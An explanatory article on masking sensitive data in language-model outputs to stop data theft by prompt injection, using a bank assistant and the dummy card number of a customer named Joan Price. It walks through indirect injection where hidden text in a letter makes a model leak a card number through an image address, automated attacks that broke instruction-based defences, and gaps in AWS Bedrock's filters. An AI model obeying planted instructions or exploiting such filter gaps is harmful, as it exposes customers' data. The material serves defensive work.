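# Masking sensitive data in the outbound traffic of language models as a defence against data theft by crafted prompts

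## What masking outbound traffic means and which attacks it is aimed at

Output masking is a security measure for applications built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots and assistants. Software scans the model's output for sensitive values such as card numbers, passwords or health details, and replaces them before anyone outside receives the text. Well before chatbots, companies did much the same to email and file transfers under the name data loss prevention. In *A Cost-Effective Method to Prevent Data Exfiltration from LLM Prompt Responses*, Namer, Miller and colleagues (2023) proposed putting a language model behind such a system. The system gives each answer a risk score and sends any answer above a threshold to a second model trained to find confidential data. It then masks, removes or blocks what that model found.

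The attacker uses a crafted prompt, which is text written to make a model reveal data or act against its operator's wishes. Security practitioners call this prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked it first and disclosure of sensitive information second in its August 2026 list for language model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP argues that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clean successes reach a public database. That may well be right, but it is difficult to check. Disclosure, by contrast, ranks high both in recorded incidents and among practitioners' concerns.

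### One card number and three places for a mask

For example, a bank might have a customer-service assistant on its website. The bank's database holds a customer's name, Joan Price, her balance of $1,204, and her card number, 4111 1111 1111 1111 (a dummy that programmers use for testing). Someone types a crafted prompt into the chat window to get the card number.

The number is stored in the database. When a question about the account arrives, the application fetches the record and combines it with the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's question in one text. That text goes into the model's context window, which holds everything the model can read when it writes a reply. Fetching documents and giving them to the model along with the question is a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The application then sends the model's reply to the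 user's browser.

Nothing in this chain limits the reply to the part of the record the question called for. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that users can sometimes get whole database rows or passages of a PDF out of a RAG application just by asking, even though the application supplied that material only for a summary.

An application can mask sensitive data before it reaches the model. If the application removes a card number from a record before building the context, a crafted prompt cannot extract the number, whatever else it makes the model do. However, the assistant can no longer do work that needs the number unless the application restores the real value afterwards (unmasking), which brings back some of the risk.

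Masking can also happen after the model, between the finished reply and the browser. The model can then work with the full record, and the application still has the user's identity when it decides what to mask. Google's Android Developers guide *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* recommends both cleaning data before it reaches the model and redacting the final output. *SafeGPT* (2026), a research design for companies, also puts a guard on each side of the model.

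The last position is a gateway at the network edge, through which all traffic leaves the operator's systems. A gateway covers the most traffic because it also handles requests that never appear in a chat reply. However, it has the least context, since it receives the data and the destination but usually no record of which customer was chatting or why the request was sent. The operator also has to decrypt the traffic before the gateway can inspect it.

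That wider coverage matters more when the assistant is an agent, meaning a model that can call tools and take several steps on its own. The surrounding software prompts the model, carries out the tool call it writes, feeds the result back and prompts it again. If the bank's assistant can send email or open web pages, the card number can leak through those channels as well as through the reply, and each channel needs its own mask.

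### Two attackers

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the application. For example, a stranger opens the bank's chat window and tries to talk the assistant into revealing Joan Price's card number. The number must not appear in anything the stranger receives, and ideally the application should never fetch her record for a stranger. Masking is therefore a backup to ordinary access control against this attacker. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises operators to limit the model's access to what the user may see, and to add output checks as well.

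The second attacker works from outside the chat, placing the crafted prompt in an email, document or web page that the model reads while serving an innocent user. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described how an outsider can steal data remotely by planting instructions in material that the application is likely to retrieve. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening system approves it.

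An employee at the bank with full rights to Joan Price's record might ask the assistant to summarise a letter of complaint and check it against her account. An outsider wrote the letter and hid instructions in it. The letter and the record are then in the same context window. The model writes the summary and, following the hidden instructions, adds an image whose web address contains the card number. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the number to the outsider's server as part of the request. NIST lists both image loading and queries to attacker-controlled addresses among the demonstrated ways to carry data out.

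Access control does not block the request for the card number, because the employee is authorised to see it and asked for the record for a legitimate reason. A mask that checks only whether this user may see the number will also let it through, in both the summary and the image address. But the image address sends the number to somebody else, whom the employee's permission does not cover. The masking rule therefore has to depend on where each copy is going, so that the number can appear as text on the employee's screen but not in a request to an unknown server. An operator who cannot tell the destinations apart can still hide the number, but only by hiding it from everybody, including the employee.

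David C treats this as a case of the "confused deputy", an old security term for a privileged component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, classes prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks. It classes sensitive disclosure separately, with data exfiltration (moving data to someone not entitled to it). The separation is useful here because masking addresses only exfiltration. Even with perfect masking, the model may still have followed the instructions in the letter, and the summary on the employee's screen may still be false.

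### What goes in the number's place

People use "masking" loosely for any replacement of a sensitive value, and also for the narrower habit of covering most of the digits. On Joan Price's card the options look like this:

| Treatment | What the recipient gets | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The card on file is [removed]. | Only the fact that something stood there |
| Partial masking | The card on file is XXXX XXXX XXXX 1111. | The last four digits |
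| Placeholder | The card on file is [CARD_1]. | The type of value, and which mentions belong together |
| Reversible replacement | The card on file is [CARD_1]. | The operator keeps a table that links [CARD_1] to the number |
| Blocking | Sorry, I can't help with that. | Nothing of the reply |

Reversible replacement substitutes a token that looks the same to an outsider as a plain placeholder, but the application keeps a table linking each token to the original value so that it can restore the value for someone entitled to see it. This gives attackers a reason to steal the table. If the application restores the values before the attacker's copy is sent, that copy will contain the original data.

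Microsoft's Presidio, a free toolkit that *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes as the current state of practice in companies, offers placeholders, masking and hashing, which replaces a value with a fixed-length string computed from it. Hashing protects card numbers poorly. If an attacker has the first six digits, which identify the issuer, and the last four, only six digits remain unknown. That leaves a million combinations, and the check built into card numbers rules out nine-tenths of them. A computer can hash the remaining 100,000 almost instantly and find the match, unless the operator has mixed a secret key into the hash. *SurrogateShield* uses surrogates, realistic false values that keep the text readable. A bank employee might mistake a false card number for the real one, so operators need to consider who will read the result.

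Blocking the whole message protects a sensitive value best, but it also does the most harm when the detector is wrong. For example, a customer who asks about opening hours and happens to quote an order number gets no answer.

### How detectors find sensitive values

Before software can replace a value it has to find it. The component that does so is the detector.

The simplest detector matches a pattern, which for payment cards is thirteen to nineteen digits in a row, perhaps with spaces or hyphens. Many order numbers also match, so the detector adds a checksum, a small calculation that genuine numbers satisfy. The Luhn rule for card numbers doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The total must be divisible by ten. In Joan Price's number, the doubled 4 gives 8, the seven doubled 1s give 14, and the other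 digits add 8, for a total of 30. Nine out of ten random strings of digits fail the test.

Patterns work well on values with a fixed format. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) ran Presidio on 100 tidy synthetic examples and 560 messy ones full of run-on text, abbreviations and typing errors. It found every US Social Security number in both sets, but its detection rate for card numbers was 90% in the tidy text and 70% in the messy text. Real paperwork is harder than templates. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scanned documents, Presidio caught 97% of the documents that contained a Social Security number, Google's service 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. Patterns don't work on names, which have no fixed format, and they cannot establish whose number they have found. In the same audit, the address and telephone detectors did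 not distinguish a person's home from an employer's office.

Trained entity recognisers can find names. They learn from text in which people have marked the names, places and organisations, then label new text using the words and their surroundings. "Price" is an ordinary English word, and only the capital letter, the "Joan" before it and the rest of the sentence suggest a customer. SpaCy, a widely used recogniser, found 95% of personal names even in the messy examples of Zafar and Nowaczyk. Its recall on places fell from 72.5% to 45.7%, partly because the synthetic data contained invented towns that appeared in no training text. Recognisers can also learn a company's own vocabulary. *SafeGPT* runs fast patterns first, then a recogniser tuned on company data to pick up internal project names and customers.

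A language model with suitable instructions can also do the recogniser's job. The small model that Zafar and Nowaczyk tested, Qwen2.5-3B, had the best overall score but missed 22% of the names in messy text and labelled nearly half of the card numbers there as Social Security numbers. The mislabelling matters less for masking, since a mask that covers both types would hide the digits under either label. However, their scoring can also overstate the protection, because it accepted any overlap between the detector's mark and the true value. A detector that marked half of Joan Price's card number would have counted as successful, even though the mask left the other half visible. NIST warns that when one model checks another, attackers can target the detector as well, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it checks.

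Exact matching searches each reply for secret values that the application keeps in a list. Because it doesn't rely on a value's format, it finds a password that looks like an ordinary word as easily as a card number, and it ignores a dummy number from a manual unless someone has put that number on the list. It misses values that aren't on the list and listed values written in another form, such as digits spelled out as words. The list itself also has to be protected.

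The last kind of detector relies on database labels instead of reading the text. The designer of the bank's database labels the card number column as sensitive, and the application masks everything that comes from that column, whatever its format. But if an employee once typed Joan Price's card number into the free-text notes on her account, the application would not mask it there, because the notes column has no such label. The labels are also lost when data passes through the model, which receives and produces only text, so they are mainly useful for masking data before it reaches the model.

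### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how good a detector is. Suppose a day's replies contain ten sensitive items, and the detector flags twelve stretches of text, of which nine are sensitive and three are harmless order numbers. Recall is the share of the sensitive items that the detector found, 9 out of 10, or 0.9. Precision is the share of the flagged items that were sensitive, 9 out of 12, or 0.75. Setting the detector to flag more freely usually raises recall but lowers precision.

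Precision falls when leaks are rare, as they are in most traffic. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) warns that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag a lot of harmless traffic, so it compares detectors at a setting where each raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of real user conversations. Even at that setting, if 100 conversations in 100,000 contain a leak, a detector with a recall of 0.9 would flag 90 leaks and about 100 harmless conversations, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

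Recall has a different weakness because nobody wrote the benchmark text to get past the detector. If recall were 0.9 and misses were random, an attacker with ten tries would have a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of succeeding at least once. Real misses are not random, and an attacker who finds a format that the detector misses can keep using it.

### Why operators want the control outside the model

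A simpler alternative to masking is to instruct the model never to reveal card numbers. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* says such instructions help, but that the model may not follow them and prompt injection can bypass them. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which attackers put commands into a form field. Engineers solved it by making the database handle commands and data separately. David C points out that a language model has no such separation to enforce, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the operator's rule and the attacker's text. He recommends safeguards in deterministic software that limit what the system can do.

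Screening incoming prompts for signs of attack is not enough to prevent leaks. Unlike masking data before it reaches the model, screening leaves sensitive data such as card numbers in place, and attackers can keep rephrasing their prompts to get past it. Some leaks involve no suspicious prompt at all. *CTIGuardian* (2025) found that a model revealed sensitive training data in answer to harmless-looking questions. Masking the output works on the text itself, whatever the model was persuaded to do. For example, an exact-match filter for the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 will match it whether the model writes it in a poem, a piece of code or a reply to an auditor.

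*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on a model with three secrets in its system prompt. An automated attacker sent ten prompts a round, kept the most successful and rewrote them, for up to 500 rounds. All the defences that consisted of instructions to the model eventually failed. Simple rules against disclosure lasted 49 rounds, and the most durable arrangement, with security rules at both ends of the prompt, lasted 277. Screening the incoming prompts failed soonest, at round 39. A filter in separate application code, which blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

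The filter's zero is less impressive than it looks, because Deep and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that sells security testing, counted a leak only when a secret, the assistant's assigned name or a run of words from the system prompt appeared verbatim in the reply. The filter also searched for verbatim text, so it was bound to do well by that measure. They acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret would have escaped both the filter and the scorer. They also ran all the other defences together without the filter, and the worst score in 5,000 attacks was 0.10, on a scale where a single secret earns 0.30, so no secret came out verbatim in that run either. The case for an outside control is still good, because each instruction-based defence on its own eventually let secrets through word for word, and the filter stopped that. The experiment did not measure how much an attacker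 could have carried past the filter in another form.

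## Amazon's guidance: mask every path out of an AI agent

The filter that Deep and colleagues tested covered only the reply to the user. An agent may also write notes to a memory store, pass work to other agents, call tools and leave entries in logs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out language models through its Bedrock service and publishes advice on building agents with them. Its *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* probably makes the strongest practical case for output masking. AWS starts from the premise that "every output path is a potential exfiltration path" and gives a reason for nearly every part of the design.

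### How the design works

AWS first warns against relying on the model to hold back sensitive values, which it names as one of three design mistakes. It says that models can output personal data and credentials, especially when a tool or a retrieved document has put them in the context. The bank's assistant always has such data in its context, because it can't answer a question about Joan Price's account without her record.

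The filter therefore runs in middleware, software that sits between the agent and every destination the agent writes to. The middleware filters each piece of output and passes on only the filtered text.

To stop a hostile user, the filter has to run on the operator's servers. Android Developers suggests redacting model output inside the phone app. That keeps sensitive data off the screen, but an attacker who owns the phone may be able to read the text before the app redacts it. Deep and colleagues mention live applications that kept their prompts in the browser's code, where a user could change them. They point out that if an operator handled replies the same way, users could bypass the output filter too.

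AWS names four kinds of output that should pass through the filter: replies to users, messages between agents, writes to memory, and audit logs. Filtering only the replies is another of the three mistakes it lists, because crafted prompts can also leak data through channels the user doesn't see. Suppose the bank's assistant passes a complaint to a second agent that writes to outside contractors. The reply to the customer may contain no sensitive data while the message to the second agent includes the card number, which that agent then puts in a letter to a contractor. If the filter also covers messages between agents, the second agent never receives the number.

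Some agents need the real value, though. A payments agent that receives a placeholder cannot charge the card. HKU SPACE's *Integrate tokenization with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails for secure data handling* says that generic placeholders deprive downstream applications of data they may need for legitimate work. It proposes tokenisation, a form of reversible replacement.

A filter also slows the conversation down. Chat applications usually stream a reply word by word, but a filter needs the full reply to judge it properly. *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, discusses whether the operator should hold the reply back until the check is complete, or stream it and wipe the screen if the filter finds something. By the time the screen is wiped, the user may have read the reply, and an attacker's software will have saved it.

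### Masking most values and blocking credentials

The operator chooses what the filter does when it finds each type of data. AWS advises MASK for most types, because the rest of the reply stays useful, and BLOCK for credentials and private keys, "where masking isn't enough". It does not explain why masking isn't enough for these, but there are some likely reasons. If a detector marks only part of a password, the rest stays readable. A reply that contains a database password may well also contain the database's address and user name. And hardly any legitimate reply to a bank customer contains a private key, so blocking replies that do would rarely withhold a legitimate one.

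The drawback is greater for software developers, whose ordinary work is full of strings that look like credentials. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents a competing filter for coding agents, criticises pattern-based systems because they cannot distinguish a live AWS access key from an example in a manual. A BLOCK rule could withhold the whole answer from a developer who asked how to set up a key file.

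A company also has sensitive data that no general product covers, such as the code names the bank might use for customers under investigation. For such data, AWS recommends Amazon Comprehend, its text-analysis service, which can train a recogniser on the company's examples. A small function then calls Comprehend on each output before the application returns it.

The remaining mistake on AWS's list is masking too much. If the filter removes legitimate content along with sensitive data, the output gets worse and users find ways around the filter. This is a serious worry when every path has the same filter, because one rule cannot suit both the bank employee and the unknown server in the hidden image address. The operator can use a different filter for each path, but must then decide who receives the data on each one.

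### A rise in detections as an alarm

AWS recommends that the middleware log each decision, with the type of data, the action taken and the destination. An alarm in CloudWatch, its monitoring service, goes off when detections rise above their usual rate. AWS reasons that an agent which keeps producing sensitive data may be following a crafted prompt, even if the filter is catching every value. The alarm lets the operator investigate while the filter is still blocking the data.

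How well this works depends on how many detections the attacker triggers. Say the bank's filter normally masks about 50 values an hour. If detections are independent, chance alone will typically move that figure by about seven either way (the square root of 50). An attacker who tries 200 prompts in an hour, and gets the model to write a card number in response to half of them, raises the count to about 150, which anyone watching would notice. Five attempts an hour would not stand out from the ordinary variation, and neither would a single email whose hidden instructions work the first time.

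The alarm also counts only what the detector catches. If an attacker finds a form of the number that the detector misses, the number leaves without being counted.

Attackers often fail many times before they break through. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, the defences that eventually broke kept the attacker's success near zero for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then leaked nearly everything in a single round. Fragments of the system prompt tended to leak earlier than the secrets, which came out only at the breakthrough. An alarm that counted both would probably have gone off much earlier than one that counted only secrets, which would not have gone off for most of the campaign. FINOS suggests also counting the model's standard refusals, since a run of them can mean that somebody is looking for a weak spot.

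### One reply through Bedrock's filter

The product behind the guidance is Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that operators attach to their calls to a model. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes the filter for personally identifiable information (PII). It has 31 built-in types of data, including names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers, ages, passwords, card and bank details, IP addresses, web addresses, AWS's own access keys, and official numbers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Operators can add their own patterns.

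Apart from those custom patterns, the filter is a trained model. AWS calls it probabilistic and dependent on context. The filter sits outside the language model, as David C of the National Cyber Security Centre wanted, but most of it is not the deterministic software he asked for.

The filter's built-in list is also narrower than AWS's guidance implies. AWS advises operators to block private keys and counts API keys among the data covered, but the filter's documentation lists no specific type for private keys or other companies' API keys, so a careful operator would add a pattern for each. Dates of birth, diagnoses and account balances have no type either. Custom patterns cannot include conditions on the text before or after a match, so the bank could not tell the filter to mask ten digits only when the word "account" comes before them, unless the pattern matched that word as well.

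To follow one reply through, suppose the bank masks names, email addresses and card numbers in responses, and leaves prompts unmasked so that the model can work with the record. A stranger's crafted prompt succeeds and the model writes:

> Joan Price's card number is 4111 1111 1111 1111. Her balance is $1,204, and we write to her at joan.price@example.com.

If the filter finds all three values, the stranger receives:

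> {NAME}'s card number is {CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD_NUMBER}. Her balance is $1,204, and we write to her at {EMAIL}.

The balance gets through because no rule covers it. If the bank had set BLOCK for card numbers, the stranger would have received only a message the bank had written in advance.

The filter can also withhold information from honest customers. It recognises card numbers even when only the last four digits are present, so a customer who asks which card is on file may get a placeholder instead of those digits. In a very terse reply, the filter may miss sensitive data, and an attacker has some influence over how the reply is worded. AWS advises against giving the filter single words or short phrases, because it relies on the surrounding text to tell, for example, an encryption key from a user ID.

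The reply is only one copy of the number. Others may exist elsewhere in the same system, and AWS's documentation sets out what happens to them:

| Where the card number appears | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| The reply to the user | Replaces it with {CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD_NUMBER} |
| An argument that the model writes into a tool call | Leaves it as it is |
| A tool result that the application returns to the model | Leaves it as it is |
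| The request stored in Bedrock's invocation log | Leaves it as it is |
| The trace that reports what the filter matched | Includes the original value on purpose |

The gap in tool calls is the most serious. In AWS's example, a model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes it to a file unmasked. If the bank's assistant can send email, the stranger could see a placeholder in the chat while the full card number goes out in a message. The four paths in AWS's guidance do not include tool calls by name, so an operator could follow the list exactly and still leave them unmasked.

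Image addresses in a reply are different, because they are part of the text that the filter evaluates. Masking every web address would remove the one that carries the card number in the letter-of-complaint example. It would also remove every useful link. (Later cases show what happened when a vendor left such channels open.)

AWS includes the matched value in the trace so that the application can use it in its own logic. A developer who follows the advice on logging by copying the whole trace into the audit log therefore stores the card number in the record meant to show its removal. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre likewise tells operators to keep enough evidence to investigate a leak while making sure the logs do not leak data too. AWS points to a separate masking feature in CloudWatch for the invocation log.

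### What the agent remembers

Memory is a gap in masking that an operator could easily overlook. AWS's *Memory types* describes the two parts of AgentCore Memory, a store AWS sells for agents. Short-term memory saves each question and reply in raw form, so the agent can reload the conversation after a restart or when a customer returns a week later. A background process then extracts summaries, facts and preferences from these records and saves them as long-term memory.

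According to AWS, the built-in extraction methods filter personal data out of long-term memory by default, but short-term memory keeps the original text. If Joan Price types her card number into the chat, masking the assistant's replies leaves the number in the saved copy of her message. When she returns, the agent can fetch the old session and put the number back in the model's context. A crafted prompt in a document the agent reads during the new session could then instruct the agent to disclose it.

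AWS suggests running the filter before writing to short-term memory for operators whose compliance rules forbid storing personal data in any form. The security argument seems to apply more widely, since any agent that reloads old conversations also reloads the sensitive data in them. However, the agent can then no longer recall a value that the customer expects it to have.

### Adding checks around the tools

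AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* acknowledges that the filter does not check what a model passes to a tool, and offers a partial fix. Its code uses Strands, a toolkit for writing agents, to add three checks: on the user's message before the model runs, on the arguments before a tool runs, and on the tool's result before the agent receives it. If the filter flags an argument, the code cancels the call, so the bank's email would not be sent.

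The sample code still needs work before anyone relies on it. It checks only plain-text arguments and skips numbers and nested lists. It sends each argument to the filter separately, although AWS advises against filtering short, isolated text. It also applies the operator's rules for prompts, so a bank that had turned on masking only for responses, as in the example above, would get no protection for its tool calls.

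AWS recommends combining the filter with fixed checks such as patterns and allowlists. For the bank's email tool, an allowlist of recipients might be more effective than the filter, because it would stop a message to an outsider even if the detector missed the number in it.

### OWASP's advice starts earlier

By contrast, OWASP's 2025 entry on sensitive information disclosure recommends cleaning training data, validating inputs, giving users and models access only to the data they need, and restricting the outside sources a model can draw on. It also covers user education and more specialised techniques, such as adding statistical noise and computing on encrypted data. It recommends redaction by pattern matching too, but before the model processes the text. The entry doesn't separately recommend filtering the model's output, though another entry on OWASP's list covers checking and cleaning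 it. SC Media, a security trade publication, sums up OWASP's first and most critical defence as keeping sensitive information away from the model.

Masking data before it reaches the model protects even the paths that an operator forgot to filter. AWS's design is meant for data the model needs to see, so the two work fairly well together. The bank's assistant needs Joan Price's balance to answer most questions about her account, but it almost never needs all sixteen digits of her card number. Following OWASP, the bank would remove the card number from the record before the model reads it. AWS's filter would then have less to find, and a miss would do less harm.

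### Guidance is not evidence

AWS gives sensible reasons for the design but no evidence that the filter works. It reports no trial of the design, and neither the guidance nor the filter's documentation gives a recall figure or a false-alarm rate. There also seem to be no independent tests of this filter. Deep and colleagues recorded zero leaks, but their filter already had the secret text to compare against. Bedrock's filter, using its built-in types, has to recognise an unfamiliar name or card number from its form and context, which is harder.

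In early 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, came close to a direct test. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* describes how the team set the filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms to their strictest settings and sent each platform 123 prompts that had previously drawn harmful text out of models. With the input filters off, the output filters stopped two replies on one platform, one on another and none on the third. These counts are low partly because in many cases the model had already refused, so the filter had nothing to stop. Unit 42 was also measuring harmful content, not personal data, so the results are weak evidence about masking.

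*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* provides a more relevant test of Comprehend, the service that AWS recommends for custom data. Comprehend was the Amazon detector that caught 77% of the scanned documents containing a Social Security number. The test used its standard detector on old paperwork, so the figure may not apply to a custom recogniser or to a model's clean prose. The audit also recorded eleven kinds of sensitive data, and none of the four products, including Comprehend, covered more than four of them.

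*Adaptive PII Mitigation Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more specific failure, in which Comprehend missed email addresses embedded in web links. The paper presents a competing detector, so its authors had an interest in finding faults, and Bedrock's filter may behave differently. An operator should still test for this failure, because a link is an obvious place for an attacker to put stolen data.

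## Two benchmarks of how much sensitive text automatic redaction finds

AWS publishes no recall figure for Bedrock's filter, so an operator has to look at tests of other detectors to see how much sensitive text masking misses. Two benchmarks from spring 2026 each measure redaction on hundreds of texts. Neither includes an attacker, so the results are close to a best case.

### Eight ways to protect a prompt

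*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) examines text going into a model. It compares eight ways of limiting what cloud providers learn from the prompts companies send them, since an insider might read the providers' logs or a court might demand them. Three methods alter the text by replacing sensitive values with placeholders, having a small local model rephrase the prompt, or swapping random words for similar ones. A fourth lets the local model answer the prompts it can, so those prompts are never sent to the provider. The other four hide the text from the provider during processing by running the model in sealed hardware, running its first layers on the user's machine, computing on encrypted data, or splitting the data among several servers.

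The last four matter little for output masking. They protect data from whoever processes it, but a reply has to be readable by its recipient, who may be the attacker. Agyemang and colleagues also simulated three of the four, so the zero leaks they report for those three follow from the design.

The team generated 1,300 prompts from templates and marked 4,014 sensitive stretches in them. There were 500 prompts with personal details in prose, 300 configuration files and snippets containing passwords and keys, 200 passages that identify somebody only by implication, and 300 pieces of proprietary code and logs. A stretch counted as leaked if it came through whole, or if at least four consecutive characters of it did. The leak rates for the practical techniques were:

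| Technique | Personal details | Secrets in configuration | Implied identity | Proprietary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction, patterns only | 81.2% | 52.1% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Redaction, patterns and Presidio | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| The same, plus random word changes | 17.6% | 30.3% | 95.0% | 51.7% |
| The same redaction, plus rephrasing | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Local answering alone | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
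| Local answering and redaction | 1.2% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 38.1% |
| Local answering, redaction and rephrasing | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

The low figures in the bottom rows come largely from prompts that stayed on the user's machine. The local model handled 94% of the prompts with personal details, but only 38% of those with code. An output mask cannot keep text local in this way, because the reply must go to the user, so the second row is the fairest guide to what it would miss. Some of the leaks in that row are only fragments. The rates for values that leaked whole were 7.0% for personal details, 16.2% for secrets, 11.4% for implied identity and 42.8% for code.

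### Why some data is harder to find

Among the personal details, redaction with Presidio let through no email addresses, phone numbers or Social Security numbers, but it missed 6.0% of postal addresses, 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisations' names, which often look like ordinary nouns. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation of OpenAI's free detector on 32 datasets, found much the same order, with email addresses easiest to detect, followed by phone numbers, account numbers, addresses and names. The zero miss rates are probably partly due to the tidy templates, since Presidio missed 3% of the scanned documents with Social Security numbers in the RVL-CDIP audit.

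Presidio has no built-in type for employee numbers, and 79.8% of them leaked until the team added a pattern for the format in its templates, after which none did. An operator can get the same improvement with little effort if someone knows which formats the company uses.

In configuration files, pattern matching alone caught every AWS access key, because the keys have a recognisable form, but it missed every password, because a password can be any string. In proprietary code, the sensitive parts are function names, database tables and project code names. A secret project's name looks like any other label in the program to a detector, and only somebody who knows the company could tell them apart.

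Text can also identify someone by implication, in which case there may be no value to replace. Agyemang and colleagues give the example of a finance chief whose wife works at a competitor. At the bank it might be a reply about the customer who runs the only bakery on Castle Street. Matching characters is a poor way to measure such leaks, so the team also used a small language model to judge whether each passage still identified its subject. The share rated as identifying was 95% both before and after redaction, and 100% after rephrasing. The sample was only 20 passages, so the difference between 95% and 100% is a single passage. The result is still plausible, because the relationships that identify the person are also what the passage is about, and a rewrite that keeps the meaning keeps them too.

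### RedacBench counts facts

*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measures what a reader can still infer from a text after redaction. It contains 514 texts with sensitive content: 342 emails by employees of the energy company Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and 36 student essays. A language model listed the propositions in each text, meaning the smallest facts a reader could infer from it, including unstated ones. For example, a reader may infer that somebody who attended a company's internal meeting works there.

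Jeon and colleagues derived 187 redaction policies from the propositions that might be sensitive, then marked which propositions broke which policies. Some policies are narrow, such as a rule to keep instructors' names confidential, while others cover all of an organisation's strategic information. A language model produced a first draft at each step, and two human annotators corrected it. The finished benchmark has 8,053 propositions.

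A redactor receives a text with its policies and returns a cleaned version. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judges whether each proposition can still be inferred from that version. The security score is the share of sensitive propositions that can no longer be inferred, and the utility score is the share of harmless ones that still can. If an email contains ten sensitive propositions and twenty harmless ones, and the redactor removes four of each, it scores 40% for security and 80% for utility.

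The team tested eleven language models, all from 2025, with two methods. In masking, the model removes the words that break the policy. In rewriting, it first lists the violations and then replaces them with vaguer descriptions, so that a name becomes "the employee". It can repeat this on its own output. Some of the results, with the team's own redaction by hand for comparison, were:

| Redactor and method | Security | Utility |
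|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, masking | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, masking | 51.6% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5, one rewrite | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two rewrites | 68.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| By hand, the most useful version | 62.8% | 85.2% |
| By hand, the most secure version | 72.6% | 57.5% |

GPT-5-mini removed the most, but it also removed nearly two-thirds of the harmless facts. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had the best security score for masking, so a larger model did not help much there. One of the Enron emails recommends a colleague for a bonus. Masking removed the names but left the detail that she had worked seven days a week for two months to cover for somebody on leave, from which anyone in the office could have identified her. Three rewrites removed those details, but also most of the case for the bonus.

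The hand-redacted versions suggest that software has room to improve. One automatic result had a utility score of 85.1%, almost the same as the first hand-redacted version, but a security score of only 35.9%. But even though Jeon and colleagues were redacting their own benchmark, they could not remove three-quarters of the sensitive facts without losing over 40% of the other facts.

The percentages also depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-4.1 masked the texts, the security score was 36.4% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 86.6% with GPT-5. Jeon and colleagues explain that more capable judges are stricter about accepting that a text implies something. All the judges ranked the methods in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. For security, the lenient judge is probably the better guide, since an attacker can act on a good guess.

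### What carries over to a model's replies

Both benchmarks test the redaction of existing text. An output mask does this too once the reply is complete, so the order of difficulty should be the same. The bank can expect its mask to work best on card numbers, less well on names, and worst on descriptions of people.

The leak rates themselves apply less well to a chatbot's output. Its prose is usually tidier than an office email, which should help the detector. But a model that has read a crafted prompt may be under the influence of someone trying to get past the filter, which was not the case for the templates or the Enron emails.

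Rewriting is also riskier in a reply than in an archive, because a customer who asks about a loan, for example, needs the bank's exact terms. In GPT-4.1's rewritten texts, 3.4% of the statements had no support in the original. Rewriting is also slower. In tests by Agyemang and colleagues, redaction with Presidio added under 30 milliseconds per prompt, while redaction with rephrasing took about two seconds.

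Jeon and colleagues ran one test that resembles redacting a streamed reply. They gave GPT-4.1-nano each text a sentence or short paragraph at a time, and it had to redact each piece before it received the next. Its security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because it sometimes needed a later sentence to recognise that an earlier one was sensitive. Its utility score rose from 52.6% to 60.9%, as expected when a redactor removes less.

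### Many values in one reply

Even a very good detector misses something if a reply contains enough sensitive values. If it finds each value with probability *r*, it misses *n*(1 − *r*) on average in a reply that contains *n* of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses none is *r*ⁿ. At 99% recall, a reply with 100 sensitive values leaks one on average, and the chance that none leaks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

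| Recall | Average leaks among 100 values | Chance that none of 100 leaks | Chance that none of 3 leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 73% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 86% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99.7% |

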